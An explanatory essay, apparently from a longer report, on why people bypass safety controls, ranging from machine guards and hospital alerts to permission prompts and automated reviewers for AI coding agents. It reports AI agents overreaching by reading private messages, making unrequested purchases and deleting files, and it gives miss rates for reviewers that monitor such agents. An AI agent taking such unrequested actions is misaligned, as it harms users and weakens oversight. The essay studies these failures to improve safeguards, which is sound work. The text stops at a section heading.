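A correct alert can still be a nuisance. A doctor may already know that two drugs interact and have ordered blood tests to watch for the effect, in which case the warning is accurate but calls for no action. This is why someone who knows the work judges the sample in the third step. A sample of 50 alerts is enough to distinguish a control that is usually right from one that is usually wrong, but not to reliably distinguish a rate of 1 per cent from one of 5 per cent.

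### Why operators defeat machine guards

Specialists in machine safety have studied workarounds for decades and treat them largely as a design problem. The controls they study are physical guards, interlocks and light barriers on equipment such as lathes and presses, and involve no AI. They call bypassing one of these controls "defeating" it.

The best-known study comes from the HVBG, then the federation of German accident insurers for trade and industry. For *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) surveyed about a thousand safety experts and investigated about 200 machines. *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) gives the main figures, based on 940 questionnaires. On average, the experts estimated that 37 per cent of protective devices had been defeated, 14 per cent permanently and 23 per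 cent temporarily. Safety engineers still quote the 37 per cent figure.

That figure is an average of opinions, not a count of guards. The questionnaire, available online from DGUV (German Social Accident Insurance, the HVBG's successor), asks what percentage of devices are defeated "in your opinion". The answers concern metalworking firms. A DGUV press statement applies the 37 per cent to machines, although the question was about devices and a machine can have several. The experts' opinions are good evidence that the practice was common, but weak evidence of its exact extent.

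The detailed investigations, which covered 202 cases, provide more evidence about causes. When insurers' inspectors found a defeated device, they recorded the machine, the guard and the task, and the operator could suggest improvements. On some machines, operators could not use certain operating modes without defeating a guard. In the wider survey, experts named troubleshooting 423 times and setting up the machine 372 times as work that made defeating necessary, compared with 143 times for normal automatic running. Someone tracing a fault often needs to watch the machine move, which is impossible if opening the guard stops the machine. According to *Why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks*, Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory also identified poor design as a major influence on operators of computer-controlled machine tools, who often found the guards impractical.

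DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a newer survey from 2020 to 2022. The 839 respondents, most of them safety professionals, estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2 per cent of machines. This doesn't establish a fall from 37 per cent, because the new figure is a share of machines instead of devices and covers many industries. In wood and metalworking, the estimate was 39.6 per cent. Troubleshooting was again the most commonly named task, mentioned by 63.3 per cent.

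The kind of safeguard mattered too. Of the respondents, 45.4 per cent said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as doors with interlocks, but only 14.9 per cent said so of devices such as light barriers and two-hand controls. DGUV attributes the gap to people generally finding these devices less of a hindrance. If general disregard for safety were the main cause, the gap would be hard to explain, since the same workforce would presumably disregard both kinds of safeguard.

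### Assessing the incentive task by task

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) is the current edition of ISO 14119, the standard on interlocks for machine guards. It includes a clause on designing to minimise the motivation to defeat interlocks and an annex on assessing that motivation. DGUV's research institute developed the assessment method. According to DGUV's *MaSeM*, the assessor lists the machine's operating modes and protective devices, then every task workers do inside the protected area. For each task, the assessor asks whether the device hinders or prevents the work, and what the worker would gain by defeating it. The assessor should be familiar with how the machine operates, and can do the assessment before the machine is built.

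In *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices* (2012), Franco Tomei, a Canadian safety engineer, lists 11 possible gains from defeating a guard, including faster work, a better view, less physical effort and fewer interruptions. He recommends scoring each gain and also looking at the total, since several small gains can together be enough reason to defeat the guard.

The table below applies the method to a coding agent that asks for approval before running each shell command and has no automated reviewer. The tasks, figures and ratings are invented for illustration. A double plus marks a strong incentive, a single plus a slight one, and a zero a negligible one or none.

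| Task | Can the developer do it with prompts on? | Gain from avoiding the prompt | Incentive | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests after each edit | Yes, with 50 interruptions a day | Faster work, fewer interruptions | ++ | Warns too often without reason |
| Have the agent upgrade a library overnight | No, the agent waits at the first prompt until morning | The task becomes possible | ++ | Blocks a legitimate task |
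| Run a 200-line script the agent has written | Yes, but the prompt shows the code and not its effect | Several minutes of reading saved | + | Hard to understand |
| Release a new version to customers each week | Yes, with one clear prompt | A few seconds saved | 0 | None |

An overall rating for "the permission prompt" would hide these differences, as well as how a workaround for one task can affect another. A developer who turns off all prompts for the overnight upgrade and forgets to turn them back on also loses the prompt before the weekly release, which they had no wish to avoid. A mechanic who removes one guard from a machine usually leaves the others in place, but one setting in a coding agent can remove the check on every task. For AI agents, the assessor should therefore add a column for which tasks each workaround affects.

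Machine specialists have extended the method to incentives other than the gains from a task. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes a trial of a longer checklist of 72 incentives at four companies. The incentives range from poor visibility to forgetfulness, habit, tolerant managers and the thrill of taking a risk. Safety staff assessed 37 activities on 18 machines. Workers were already bypassing the safeguard in 20 of these activities. Convenience was an incentive in 18 of the 20, and in 17 the worker had to remove the safeguard to do the job because the machine had no suitable operating mode. Habit was an incentive in 11, forgetfulness in two, and the thrill of risk in none.

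Those counts come from five safety practitioners, who could more easily notice that a guard was awkward to use than that a colleague enjoyed taking risks. The trial also can't show that the checklist predicts bypassing. The tool gives its two highest ratings only to safeguards that workers are already bypassing, so a high rating partly reflects what the assessor already knew. One company said that the checklist did not help it identify incentives. The checklist is mainly useful for keeping an investigator from settling on the first explanation.

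A lab could test whether such an assessment predicts anything for a coding agent by rating the incentives for each task before releasing the agent, then comparing the ratings with the settings people choose. If developers avoid the prompt as often for weekly releases as for test runs, the ratings are wrong or something other than the task is causing the behaviour.

### Nurses who expect to override AI alerts

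Hospitals have begun adding AI to their alerts, which allows a more direct test of the diagnosis. In *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 nurses at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, between January and March 2025. The hospital's AI tools scored patients' risk of deterioration, reordered task lists and suggested text for records. The nurses read short scenarios and rated how likely they were to override, dismiss or modify the recommendation in each. In one scenario, the tool flagged a stable patient as high-risk.

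Alert fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with repeated alerts, had the strongest association with the intention to override. Moral distress, which people feel when they know the right action but can't take it, accounted for part of that association. This indirect link was weaker among nurses who felt they could speak up in their teams. The results fit a diagnosis of too many needless warnings but don't confirm it, because the survey measured intentions at one point in time and the researchers had no logs of alerts or overrides.

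The fatigue questionnaire also overlaps with the outcome measure, which was the intention to dismiss alerts. One questionnaire item reads "I find myself dismissing on-screen alerts without fully reading them". Nurses who describe themselves as dismissive on one scale will tend to do so on the other, whatever the reason, so part of the association comes from this overlap.

A similar problem affects the three groups of nurses that Clej and colleagues describe: 26.8 per cent tended to over-trust the AI, 41.0 per cent had balanced trust, and 32.2 per cent resisted it. The researchers formed these groups from the nurses' scores for fatigue, distress, mental workload, sleep, resilience and psychological safety (how safe people feel speaking up), not from their answers about trust. The resistant group's low psychological safety is therefore partly a result of the sorting. Its stronger intention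 to override is more informative, because the researchers did not use that score to form the groups.

Clej and colleagues conclude that nurses' responses depend less on the technology than on workload, ethical strain and team climate. The study can't support that comparison because it did not measure how often each nurse saw an alert or how often the alerts were right. If the tool's alerts were as unreliable as those in the arithmetic above, a nurse who dismissed a high-risk flag for a stable patient would usually be right. Nurses may also have responded as they did because they didn't understand the tools, since only 47 of the 239 had formal training on any of them.

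A follow-up at the same hospital would need each nurse's alert counts, a clinical judgement of which alerts in a sample were false alarms, and a record of what the nurse did. If nurses overrode alerts more often on wards with a higher share of false alarms, the alerts would be the likely cause. If override rates differed widely between wards with equally reliable alerts, the investigator should look at staffing, training and how teams treat people who ask questions.

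### Clinicians who use AI without authorisation

A control can also fail because it forbids something without offering users an alternative. In the European Union, an AI tool for clinical use must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the rules for medical devices. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT had not passed one when Petersson and Holmén (2026) analysed Swedish physicians' answers about using them. A physician who consults one of these chatbots about a patient goes around the approval process without changing any setting in a hospital system.

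The survey covered 357 physicians in December 2023 and January 2024, and the researchers sorted their written answers by purpose. Some physicians used unauthorised AI for a second opinion on rare cases or possible diagnoses. Others used it to write to patients, complete documentation or keep up with research. They said they were making up for gaps in official systems, reducing their workload and finding knowledge that was hard to get elsewhere. The first two of these purposes suggest that the approved systems lacked something or took too long. But some physicians were just curious about the technology, and a better hospital system would not necessarily stop them.

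These answers explain why physicians used the tools, but not how common the practice was, and people tend to give respectable reasons for breaking a rule. The data are also nearly three years old. For a newer survey, *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, Bagla, Hanna and colleagues (2026) questioned all 70 clinicians in a hospital medicine group at one American hospital in August and September 2025. Of the 54 who replied, 36 (66.7 per cent) used AI in clinical work. With so few replies, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 53.4 to 77.8 per cent. The hospital had not endorsed any AI tool, but that is weaker than a ban, so not all of this use would count as a workaround.

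Twenty-eight of the 36 users mainly used OpenEvidence, a free service for American medical professionals that draws its answers from medical journals and guidelines. Only four used ChatGPT. They most often asked miscellaneous questions, such as what rare side effects a drug has. Their choice of tool and their questions suggest that they needed a quick way to search reliable medical literature, which a hospital could provide. This evidence fits much less well with the idea that they would use any available chatbot. Among the 18 clinicians who did not use AI, 14 preferred other resources, so the existing tools met some people's needs.

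Bagla and colleagues also cite surveys by the American Medical Association in which physicians' use of AI rose from 38 per cent in 2023 to 66 per cent in 2024. Those figures include tools that hospitals had approved, so they don't measure the growth of unauthorised use. To measure that, a hospital would have to ask clinicians which tools they used, for which tasks, and whether they knew of an approved alternative.

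### When carelessness is the better explanation

Machine specialists sometimes go too far in clearing users of blame. Otto (2019), in *Preventing the defeating of protective devices*, says that assigning blame rarely helps and that workers defeat a device only when it is an obstacle. This is a good starting assumption, because the investigator then examines the machine before the worker. But as a general law it is almost impossible to disprove, because every control takes at least a moment's effort, and an investigator determined to find an obstacle can count that as one.

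Carelessness is the better explanation when a user knows the danger, understands the control, has time to use it, and still doesn't. The most useful check is to compare the user with colleagues. If 15 of 20 developers approve the same clear prompt unread before each weekly release, the prompt or their working conditions are probably at fault. If only one does, and has the same workload and training as the others, that developer is probably at fault. The comparison has to include workload because, in the Dutch barcode study, it was far more strongly associated with workarounds than the nurse's experience was.

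People do differ under the same conditions. In the interviews by Newton and colleagues, doctors who described themselves as meticulous said they paid more attention to alerts. Some doctors became careful after making a mistake, then slipped back into clicking automatically. That relapse is to be expected if most of the alerts are false, but if most are real and easy to act on, complacency is the more likely cause.

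How long a workaround lasts is another clue to its cause. The newer German survey distinguishes between guards that workers defeat for a particular task and then restore, and guards that they leave defeated whether or not the task requires it. Restoring the guard suggests that the task was the problem, while leaving it off suggests habit, indifference or a manager who doesn't mind. For a coding agent, the equivalent comparison is between a developer who turns off prompts for one overnight job and one who leaves them off for months. Before inferring a cause, the investigator should check that the setting is easy to restore and that the developer knows it is still off.

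A manager may have approved what looks like individual carelessness. Just over half of the respondents in the DGUV survey knew of a case in which a superior was aware of a defeated safeguard. Where managers tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that 33 per cent of machines had defeated safeguards, against 22.9 per cent elsewhere. The relative difference was greatest for permanent defeats, at 10.9 against 5.7 per cent. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 22.1 against 17.2 per cent for temporary defeats, a much smaller relative difference. This would fit if the task drives temporary defeats and management attitudes have more influence on permanent ones. The same people estimated both the tolerance and the defeats, so a respondent with a poor opinion of the firm could have inflated both. Still, an investigator who finds a developer running without checks should ask whether the team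 leader knew before blaming the developer's character.

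## Measuring what a control catches before defending it

The harm from bypassing a control depends on what the control would have caught, so an investigator can't judge it just by knowing why a team bypasses the control. If developers approve every prompt without reading it, switching the prompts off does little except save them time, but switching off a control that stops nine in ten dangerous commands lets through the commands it would have stopped.

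As a formula:

extra harm from a bypass = n × b × c × h

Here b and c are again the base rate and the catch rate, n is the number of actions that now skip the control, and h is the average harm from a dangerous action that goes ahead. If c is close to zero, banning the bypass protects almost nobody, however dangerous the work is. People arguing over a bypass can easily miss this because they focus on b and h and take c for granted.

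A control's catch rate should be measured in ordinary use, because an approval prompt may catch many dangers when the user is fresh and careful but few at the end of a long afternoon. The rate should also count only the dangers that no other safeguard would have stopped. For example, a prompt about deleting files outside the project folder adds no protection if the sandbox already blocks the deletion.

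Measuring a control's catch rate requires a set of actions known to be dangerous. Real ones are rare, and those the control misses may never be discovered. Researchers can instead plant dangerous actions where they will do no damage.

### An experiment with planted commands

Anthropic reported such an experiment when it made auto mode the default in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Anthropic's chart of the results describes them as developers. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

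The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent, while the automated reviewer blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. The testers caught about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may explain the decline, but the people who reach a fiftieth prompt may also be the ones who click fastest, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random.

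People in this experiment were a poor second line of defence. The testers caught only 6 (5 per cent) of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed. If a person and the reviewer had both checked every command, they would together have stopped 943, raising the catch rate from the reviewer's 89.0 per cent to 89.6 per cent.

Anthropic was testing its own product, so it had an interest in the result, as it did with its usage figures. The testers weren't working on their own code, and developers may read more closely when their own project is at stake. Anthropic also doesn't list the planted commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were or how closely they resembled the examples used to tune the reviewer. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. The survey by Wu and colleagues provides independent but less precise support,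 finding that most developers who review code carefully still often approve some actions without close review.

The exact figure of 13.6 per cent probably doesn't apply to any particular team, but the gap is harder to dismiss. If developers on their own projects caught such commands four times as often as the testers did, they would catch 54 per cent, still well short of 89.

### Harm in real sessions

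Anthropic also compared real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

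Among flagged sessions, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained harm at that level or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, which severely limits the comparison. If the pipeline flagged 1 per cent of manual sessions and 3 per cent of auto-mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would occur in 0.063 per cent of all manual sessions and 0.072 per cent of all auto-mode sessions, so manual approval would have the slightly lower rate. Flagging rates might differ in this way if the pipeline flags blocked attempts at something dangerous even though no harm follows. Anthropic hasn't published the flagging rates needed to settle the point.

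Auto mode was also not yet the default, so the users who had switched it on may have differed from the rest in skill or in the kind of work they gave the agent. Accounts that share their data may differ from companies that refuse to. The comparison agrees with the experiment but would be weak evidence on its own.

### A trial in which people refused more often

People had a far higher catch rate in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Each of the 113 participants, all US residents who did not work in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, from sorting the morning's email to wrapping up a trip. The tasks required 11 of the actions. The other 7 were overreach, which means they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge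 pass.

Yan compared three arrangements. The 34 participants who approved or refused every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreach. Another 44, who had an automated reviewer that let some actions through and referred the rest to them, blocked 53.9 per cent. The remaining 35 set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" separately for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. They blocked about 40 per cent, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that reviewed every action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1).

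The rules did so little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. Most overreach therefore led to a prompt, and participants approved 133 of those 199 prompts. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under "allow" rules. Every action involving private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked all of it without blocking anything legitimate, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose one. They couldn't have known that when they wrote the rules. But participants also approved 24 of the 56 requests to do something that they had said, in a questionnaire before the task, the assistant should never do.

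People who had written rules approved 67 per cent of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent for people who reviewed every request by hand. Selection could explain some of this difference, since a "never" rule removes prompts that its author would probably have refused. It can't explain the weaker result overall, because the 40 per cent already includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Yan's trial doesn't show why participants approved so much. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so a satisfaction survey would not have exposed the weaker protection.

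Yan later recruited extra participants for the rules group alone, which weakens the random assignment. In the original randomised sample, which had only 16 people in the rules group, the gap was slightly wider, at 25 points.

The 53.9 per cent for automated review understates how well the reviewer detected overreach. The model in Yan's trial could allow an action or ask the user, but it could not block anything. It asked about all seven overreach actions, and participants then approved 46 per cent of them. Claude Code's reviewer blocks the action itself. A deployer choosing between products should therefore find out whether the reviewer blocks the actions it flags or asks the user about them, since users may approve overreach even when the reviewer detects all of it.

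### Why people caught 14 per cent in one trial and 60 in the other

Participants in Yan's trial saw far more actions that should have been refused than Anthropic's testers did. Seven of their 18 prompts, or 39 per cent, involved overreach, while Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous prompt in a session that might contain more than 50 harmless ones. People who have just refused one action will probably look harder at the next. Yan's whole session was also shorter than the run of prompts after which Anthropic's testers were catching 5 per cent of dangerous actions.

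The prompts themselves were easier to judge than shell commands. Understanding "Read your private messages" takes no expertise, but a shell command's effect can depend on an option or a file path that is easy to miss.

Supervision was also the participants' whole job. Yan told them to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant", whereas Anthropic's testers had coding to do, which the prompts interrupted. Yan's participants also had a kind of rehearsal before the task, when they answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own. Five of the questions described actions that the user had not requested.

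The trials also differ in what they count as a catch. Anthropic planted commands that it considered clearly dangerous. Yan counted any action outside the assigned task, though some people may have wanted those actions. Of the 34 participants who approved each action by hand, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight, probably not because they weren't paying attention. Excluding that action, they refused 68 per cent of the actions outside the task.

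The two trials differed in so many ways that nobody can say which difference mattered most. Repeating Anthropic's experiment with a plain-language description beside each command would be an easy way to test one of these differences. Meanwhile, a deployer should start from the trial that more closely resembles its own work. A developer clicking through shell commands is much like Anthropic's testers, while an office worker whose assistant occasionally asks to spend money is closer to Yan's participants.

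### Ten dangerous commands in ten thousand

Suppose a team's agents propose 10,000 commands in a month, and 10 of them are dangerous. The table applies the catch rates from the two trials to this example.

| Check | Catch rate | Dangerous commands stopped | Dangerous commands that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 10 |
| Human review after 50 prompts | 5% | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Human review, average of Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 1.4 | 8.6 |
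| Human review, as in Yan's trial | 59.6% | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Automated review, as in Anthropic's experiment | 89% | 8.9 | 1.1 |

If this team's developers resemble Anthropic's testers, switching off their prompts lets an additional 1.4 dangerous commands through each month, while switching off an automated reviewer lets through an additional 8.9. A settings log might record both as a user entering bypass mode. A manager who treats them alike will be too strict about switching off prompts or too lenient about switching off the reviewer.

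The prompts also take more time than they seem to. Participants in Yan's trial who decided on every action spent 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each. At that pace, answering 10,000 prompts takes 22 hours, or around 16 hours for each dangerous command stopped, assuming people catch them at the testers' rate. Developers who click faster will spend less time but presumably catch fewer dangerous commands.

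These are averages, and ten dangerous commands are few enough for luck to matter. If each catch is independent, reviewers like Anthropic's testers have a 23 per cent chance of stopping none of the ten. The automated reviewer has a 31 per cent chance of stopping all ten, so in most months at least one would still run.

The table also gives every dangerous command the same weight. If nine commands would each take an hour to repair and a tenth would destroy the customer database, the catch rate for the tenth matters more than the catch rate for the other nine combined. Anthropic doesn't break its 89 per cent down by severity, so a deployer should estimate the catch rate separately for the few actions it could not recover from. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice assumes users will read more carefully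 than the average tester, and neither trial measured how many dangerous shell commands such users would catch.

### The cost of false blocks

A control that blocks everything has a perfect catch rate, so that rate is useful only alongside the rate of false blocks. Anthropic did not report false blocks for the planted-command experiment. In March 2026, it had run the automated reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, and the reviewer blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones.

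At that rate, the reviewer in the example would block 40 safe commands a month along with the 8.9 dangerous ones, so about four in five blocks would be false. But a false block usually leads to a single retry, because the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. Even if each false block took a developer two minutes, the monthly total would be 80 minutes, compared with 22 hours for answering prompts.

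False blocks accumulate in long sessions. At a false-block rate of 0.4 per cent, a session of 200 checked actions has a 55 per cent chance of at least one. Anthropic reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at the payroll company Gusto since mid-May had included a block, and calls this evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work". But at the same false-block rate, sessions of only 26 checked actions would produce that many blocks even if every action were safe. Finding out how many of the blocks were right requires checking a sample of them.

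People block safe actions too. In Yan's trial, participants who had to approve or refuse each action refused 5.9 per cent of those the task required. The "never" rules in the other group stopped 31 overreach actions and 11 required ones.

A fair way to measure both how often a control catches harm and how often it blocks safe work is to pair each dangerous case with a harmless one that looks the same. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which a tool in the project secretly deletes or overwrites a file, and gave each a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool. One approver, a language model that read the whole conversation, cut the share of dangerous tasks ending in harm from 71.6 to 17.6 per cent. But it also blocked 61.8 per cent of the safe twins, so much of its success came from refusing commands it could not judge, which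 the catch rate alone would not show.

In the same tests, Claude Code's auto mode blocked only 3.9 per cent of the twins, but 62.7 per cent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The tests used an OpenAI model as the reviewer and a Chinese model as the agent, so they didn't measure the product as Anthropic ships it. But the difficulty would remain with a better model, because the command doesn't show what the tool will do.

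Catch rates depend on the kind of danger as well as the reviewer. In Anthropic's March tests, the reviewer missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Because there were so few real cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the second figure is roughly 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic drew the 52 cases from actions that an employee had refused or that were later flagged, so they exclude any danger that nobody noticed.

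Vague requests are harder still for a control to handle. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated reviewer on 128 requests, such as cancelling "my stale job" on a cluster where other people's jobs had similar names. The reviewer failed to stop 81.0 per cent of the unsafe actions and blocked 19.8 per cent of the safe ones. It missed so many unsafe actions partly because more than a third of all actions were edits to files in the project folder, which it is designed not to check. It still missed 70.3 per cent of the unsafe actions it did check.

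Ji and colleagues caution that their figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 17 per cent, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also tested a version that predates the improvements Anthropic announced in August. The 89 per cent is the better guide for a team whose agents mostly edit code and run tests, but it could be badly wrong for one that asks agents to "clean up" shared servers.

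The safest course is for a deployer to measure its own rates, using dangerous commands drawn from its own near misses and a similar but safe command for each. A small test can be enough. If developers refuse 7 of 50 planted dangerous commands, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 7 to 26 per cent. That range is too wide to compare two teams, but it rules out the possibility that developers catch most dangerous commands.

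### Barcode workarounds and medication errors

The evidence on barcode scanning, which involves no AI, comes from observing nurses when they follow the procedure and when they don't, because nobody would plant a wrong drug on a hospital trolley to see whether the nurse gives it. In *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018) compared errors with and without workarounds on the drug rounds from the Dutch observation study. The odds of an error were about three times as high when the nurse had used a workaround (adjusted odds ratio 3.06, 95 per cent confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). If 5 per cent of administrations without a workaround contained an error, that ratio would imply errors in about 14 per cent of administrations with a workaround.

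The study can't establish that workarounds caused the extra errors or that a ban would remove them. A rushed nurse is more likely to skip the scan and also more likely to make mistakes, including ones the scan wouldn't have caught. Van der Veen and colleagues found from the same observations that workarounds were more common on evening rounds and busy wards. Van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2017) published the study's plan under nearly the same title. The plan included adjustments for the hospital, the time of the round and the number of drugs per patient, among other things, but not for the number of patients per nurse.

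The types of error are another reason to doubt that departures from procedure caused them. Omissions, prescribed drugs the patient never received, made up 78 per cent of the errors, while drugs nobody had ordered made up 8 per cent and wrong doses 6 per cent. Scanning is best suited to catching a wrong drug or a wrong dose. Skipping the scan might lead to an omission if the nurse also misses a reminder on the screen, but a patient being away from the bed could equally cause both the missed dose and the departure from procedure.

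The definitions overlap as well. In the 2017 plan, a workaround was a deviation from the ward's protocols, and an error was a dose that deviated from the prescription or from hospital policy and procedures. So some of the association may come from counting one event as both a workaround and an error.

Before-and-after studies come closer to measuring what scanning catches in practice, despite workarounds. The 2017 plan cites earlier research in which errors fell from 14.4 to 9.9 per cent of observations after hospitals introduced scanning, a reduction of about 30 per cent. *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning* reports a smaller fall, from 19.5 to 15.8 per cent, at a Dutch university hospital between 2018 and 2020. That study had no comparison group, and the hospital changed how it packaged drugs at the same time, so scanning may account for only part of the fall.

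Not every error harms a patient, also. Van der Veen's doctoral thesis, *Information technology and medication safety* (2018), cites British research in which between 0.6 and 21 per cent of the administration errors that reached patients caused harm. That range is too wide for a hospital to work out from the odds ratio how many patients its workarounds injure.

Comparing incident rates between users who keep their prompts and users who bypass them has the same problem, because people may turn prompts off for the longest and riskiest jobs. A lab can avoid this by randomly assigning similar sessions to different checks, or by showing each reviewer the same planted command, as Anthropic did.

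## Recognising a workaround that is becoming dangerous

A bypass can do no harm for years and then contribute to a disaster because conditions around it have changed. Catch rates don't show when that is about to happen. Accident investigators have the most detailed evidence of how it happens, because they recover recordings and equipment and trace decisions made years earlier. They have documented it in an air crash, a chemical explosion, a collision at sea and a friendly-fire shooting. None of these accidents involved AI, but in each one people had bypassed a control for ordinary reasons, and few others knew. Two failures of AI agents in 2025 shared some of these features.

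### A temporary change that lasted thirty months

On 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 hit a hill about three miles from the airport on Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. Controllers on the island had a computer system that could warn them when an aircraft was too low, so they could alert its pilots by radio. But the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs American air traffic control, had switched off nearly all of the system's warnings.

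The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) reports that the FAA installed Guam's warning system in 1990 to cover a radius of 55 nautical miles around the radar. Controllers thought many of its warnings were false. The Guam facility asked for a change, and the FAA's regional office approved it. From February 1995, new software suppressed every warning within 54 nautical miles. The system kept running, but it covered only a ring one nautical mile wide, or 3.6 per cent of the original area.

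FAA officials later described the change as temporary, but it stayed in place, and a software update in April 1996 carried it over. After the crash, the FAA could not explain the specific reason for the change.

FAA inspectors evaluated the system in July 1995 and noted that the warnings were off, but they classed this as "informational" because the agency had no policy on the matter, so nobody had to follow it up. Inspectors didn't mention it in the next evaluation, in April 1997. Between those evaluations, the FAA told the NTSB that it had checked the warning zones around runways at 190 facilities, including Guam's, and that all were correctly aligned, but a correctly aligned zone can still have its warnings switched off. The FAA had issued guidance by October 1993 on keeping such switched-off areas small, after an airliner near Kansas City hit cables inside one. It delivered the Guam software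 three months later.

Other protections were also missing on the night of the crash. The radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, and the approach controller stopped monitoring the flight after handing it over to the tower, which had no working radar display. It was raining, and the captain was tired and expected to see the runway. The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the captain's handling of the approach and his crew's failure to check it, and named the FAA's suppression of the warnings as a contributing factor.

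In a simulation with the original settings, the system gave a warning 64 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that this was enough time for the approach controller to call the tower and for the tower to call the crew. That conclusion may be too confident. The FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, its summary of the accident, says the agency suppressed the warnings because of "reliability concerns", and those concerns were real. After the FAA restored the system with adjusted settings, controllers had about 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, they would have had about 16,000 between February 1995 and the crash, and the approach controller might have ignored the real warning.

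The missing end date still made the bypass more dangerous, because a longer bypass is more likely to coincide with a rare situation in which only this control would help. If such situations arise on average once in five years, a one-day bypass has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of coinciding with one, and a thirty-month bypass has about a 39 per cent chance.

### A bypass that nobody else could see

At the Formosa Plastics factory in Illiopolis, Illinois, workers made PVC in pressurised reactors filled with vinyl chloride, a highly flammable chemical. An interlock kept the valve at the bottom of each reactor shut while the pressure inside was above 10 pounds per square inch. On 23 April 2004, an operator bypassed the interlock on a reactor in use, and the resulting explosion killed five people.

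The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007) explains why a bypass existed. If a batch overheated, operators could relieve the pressure by connecting the reactor to an empty one, but this meant opening the bottom valve while the interlock held it shut. The factory's previous owner, Borden Chemical, had therefore provided an emergency air hose, fitted with quick connectors, that opened the valve directly. Under the procedure, a supervisor had to authorise the hose's use but did not have to be present.

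The operator died, so the Chemical Safety Board had to infer what he did from valve and hose positions and from interviews. He had been cleaning one reactor and needed to drain it. He probably went by mistake to another, which stood in the same position in a different group of four. The interlock correctly kept that reactor's valve shut because the reactor was at a pressure of about 70 pounds per square inch. Believing that it held only cleaning water, he probably took the locked valve for a fault and connected the emergency hose.

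The operator could have found out why the valve was shut, but the pressure readings were on the floor above and operators did not normally carry radios. Each area used to have a group leader who knew when the bypass was appropriate. Formosa abolished that job when it bought the factory in 2002, leaving one shift supervisor for the whole site.

The hose gave no signal that anyone was using it. Operators on the upper floor saw the pressure fall, probably assumed that equipment had failed, and stayed to vent the reactor while flammable gas collected below them. If they had known that someone had opened the valve by hand, they might have understood the danger sooner, but the factory also hadn't held a drill for a large release in more than ten years.

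About two months earlier, an operator had used the same bypass hose without permission on the wrong reactor, one still in use. Its contents went into a tank meant for finished batches, and vinyl chloride escaped through the tank's vent. Managers retrained the operators and set a deadline of 1 April for redesigning the bypass. Staff met several times but couldn't agree on a design, and the explosion came 22 days after the deadline. Borden's safety analysts had recommended in 1992 that a supervisor witness every bypass and that the hose require a key. In 1999, another Borden team recognised that emptying a working reactor could cause a fire and injuries, but it accepted the interlock, the written procedure and training as sufficient.

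Formosa's managers also knew that an operator at the company's Baton Rouge factory had opened the wrong reactor in 2003. Baton Rouge had no such interlock, so they thought the operations too different and took no action. The Chemical Safety Board thought they should have recognised that in both cases a person could go to the wrong reactor and get past whatever protected it. Among the root causes, it listed both companies' failure to plan for human error and Formosa's reliance on a written procedure to control a potentially catastrophic hazard.

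Someone supervising an AI agent can make the same mistake as the operator. If most of an automated reviewer's blocks are false alarms, a developer will reasonably suspect that the next one is too, but switching the reviewer off before finding out what it blocked is dangerous.

### A setting that removed more than the captain knew

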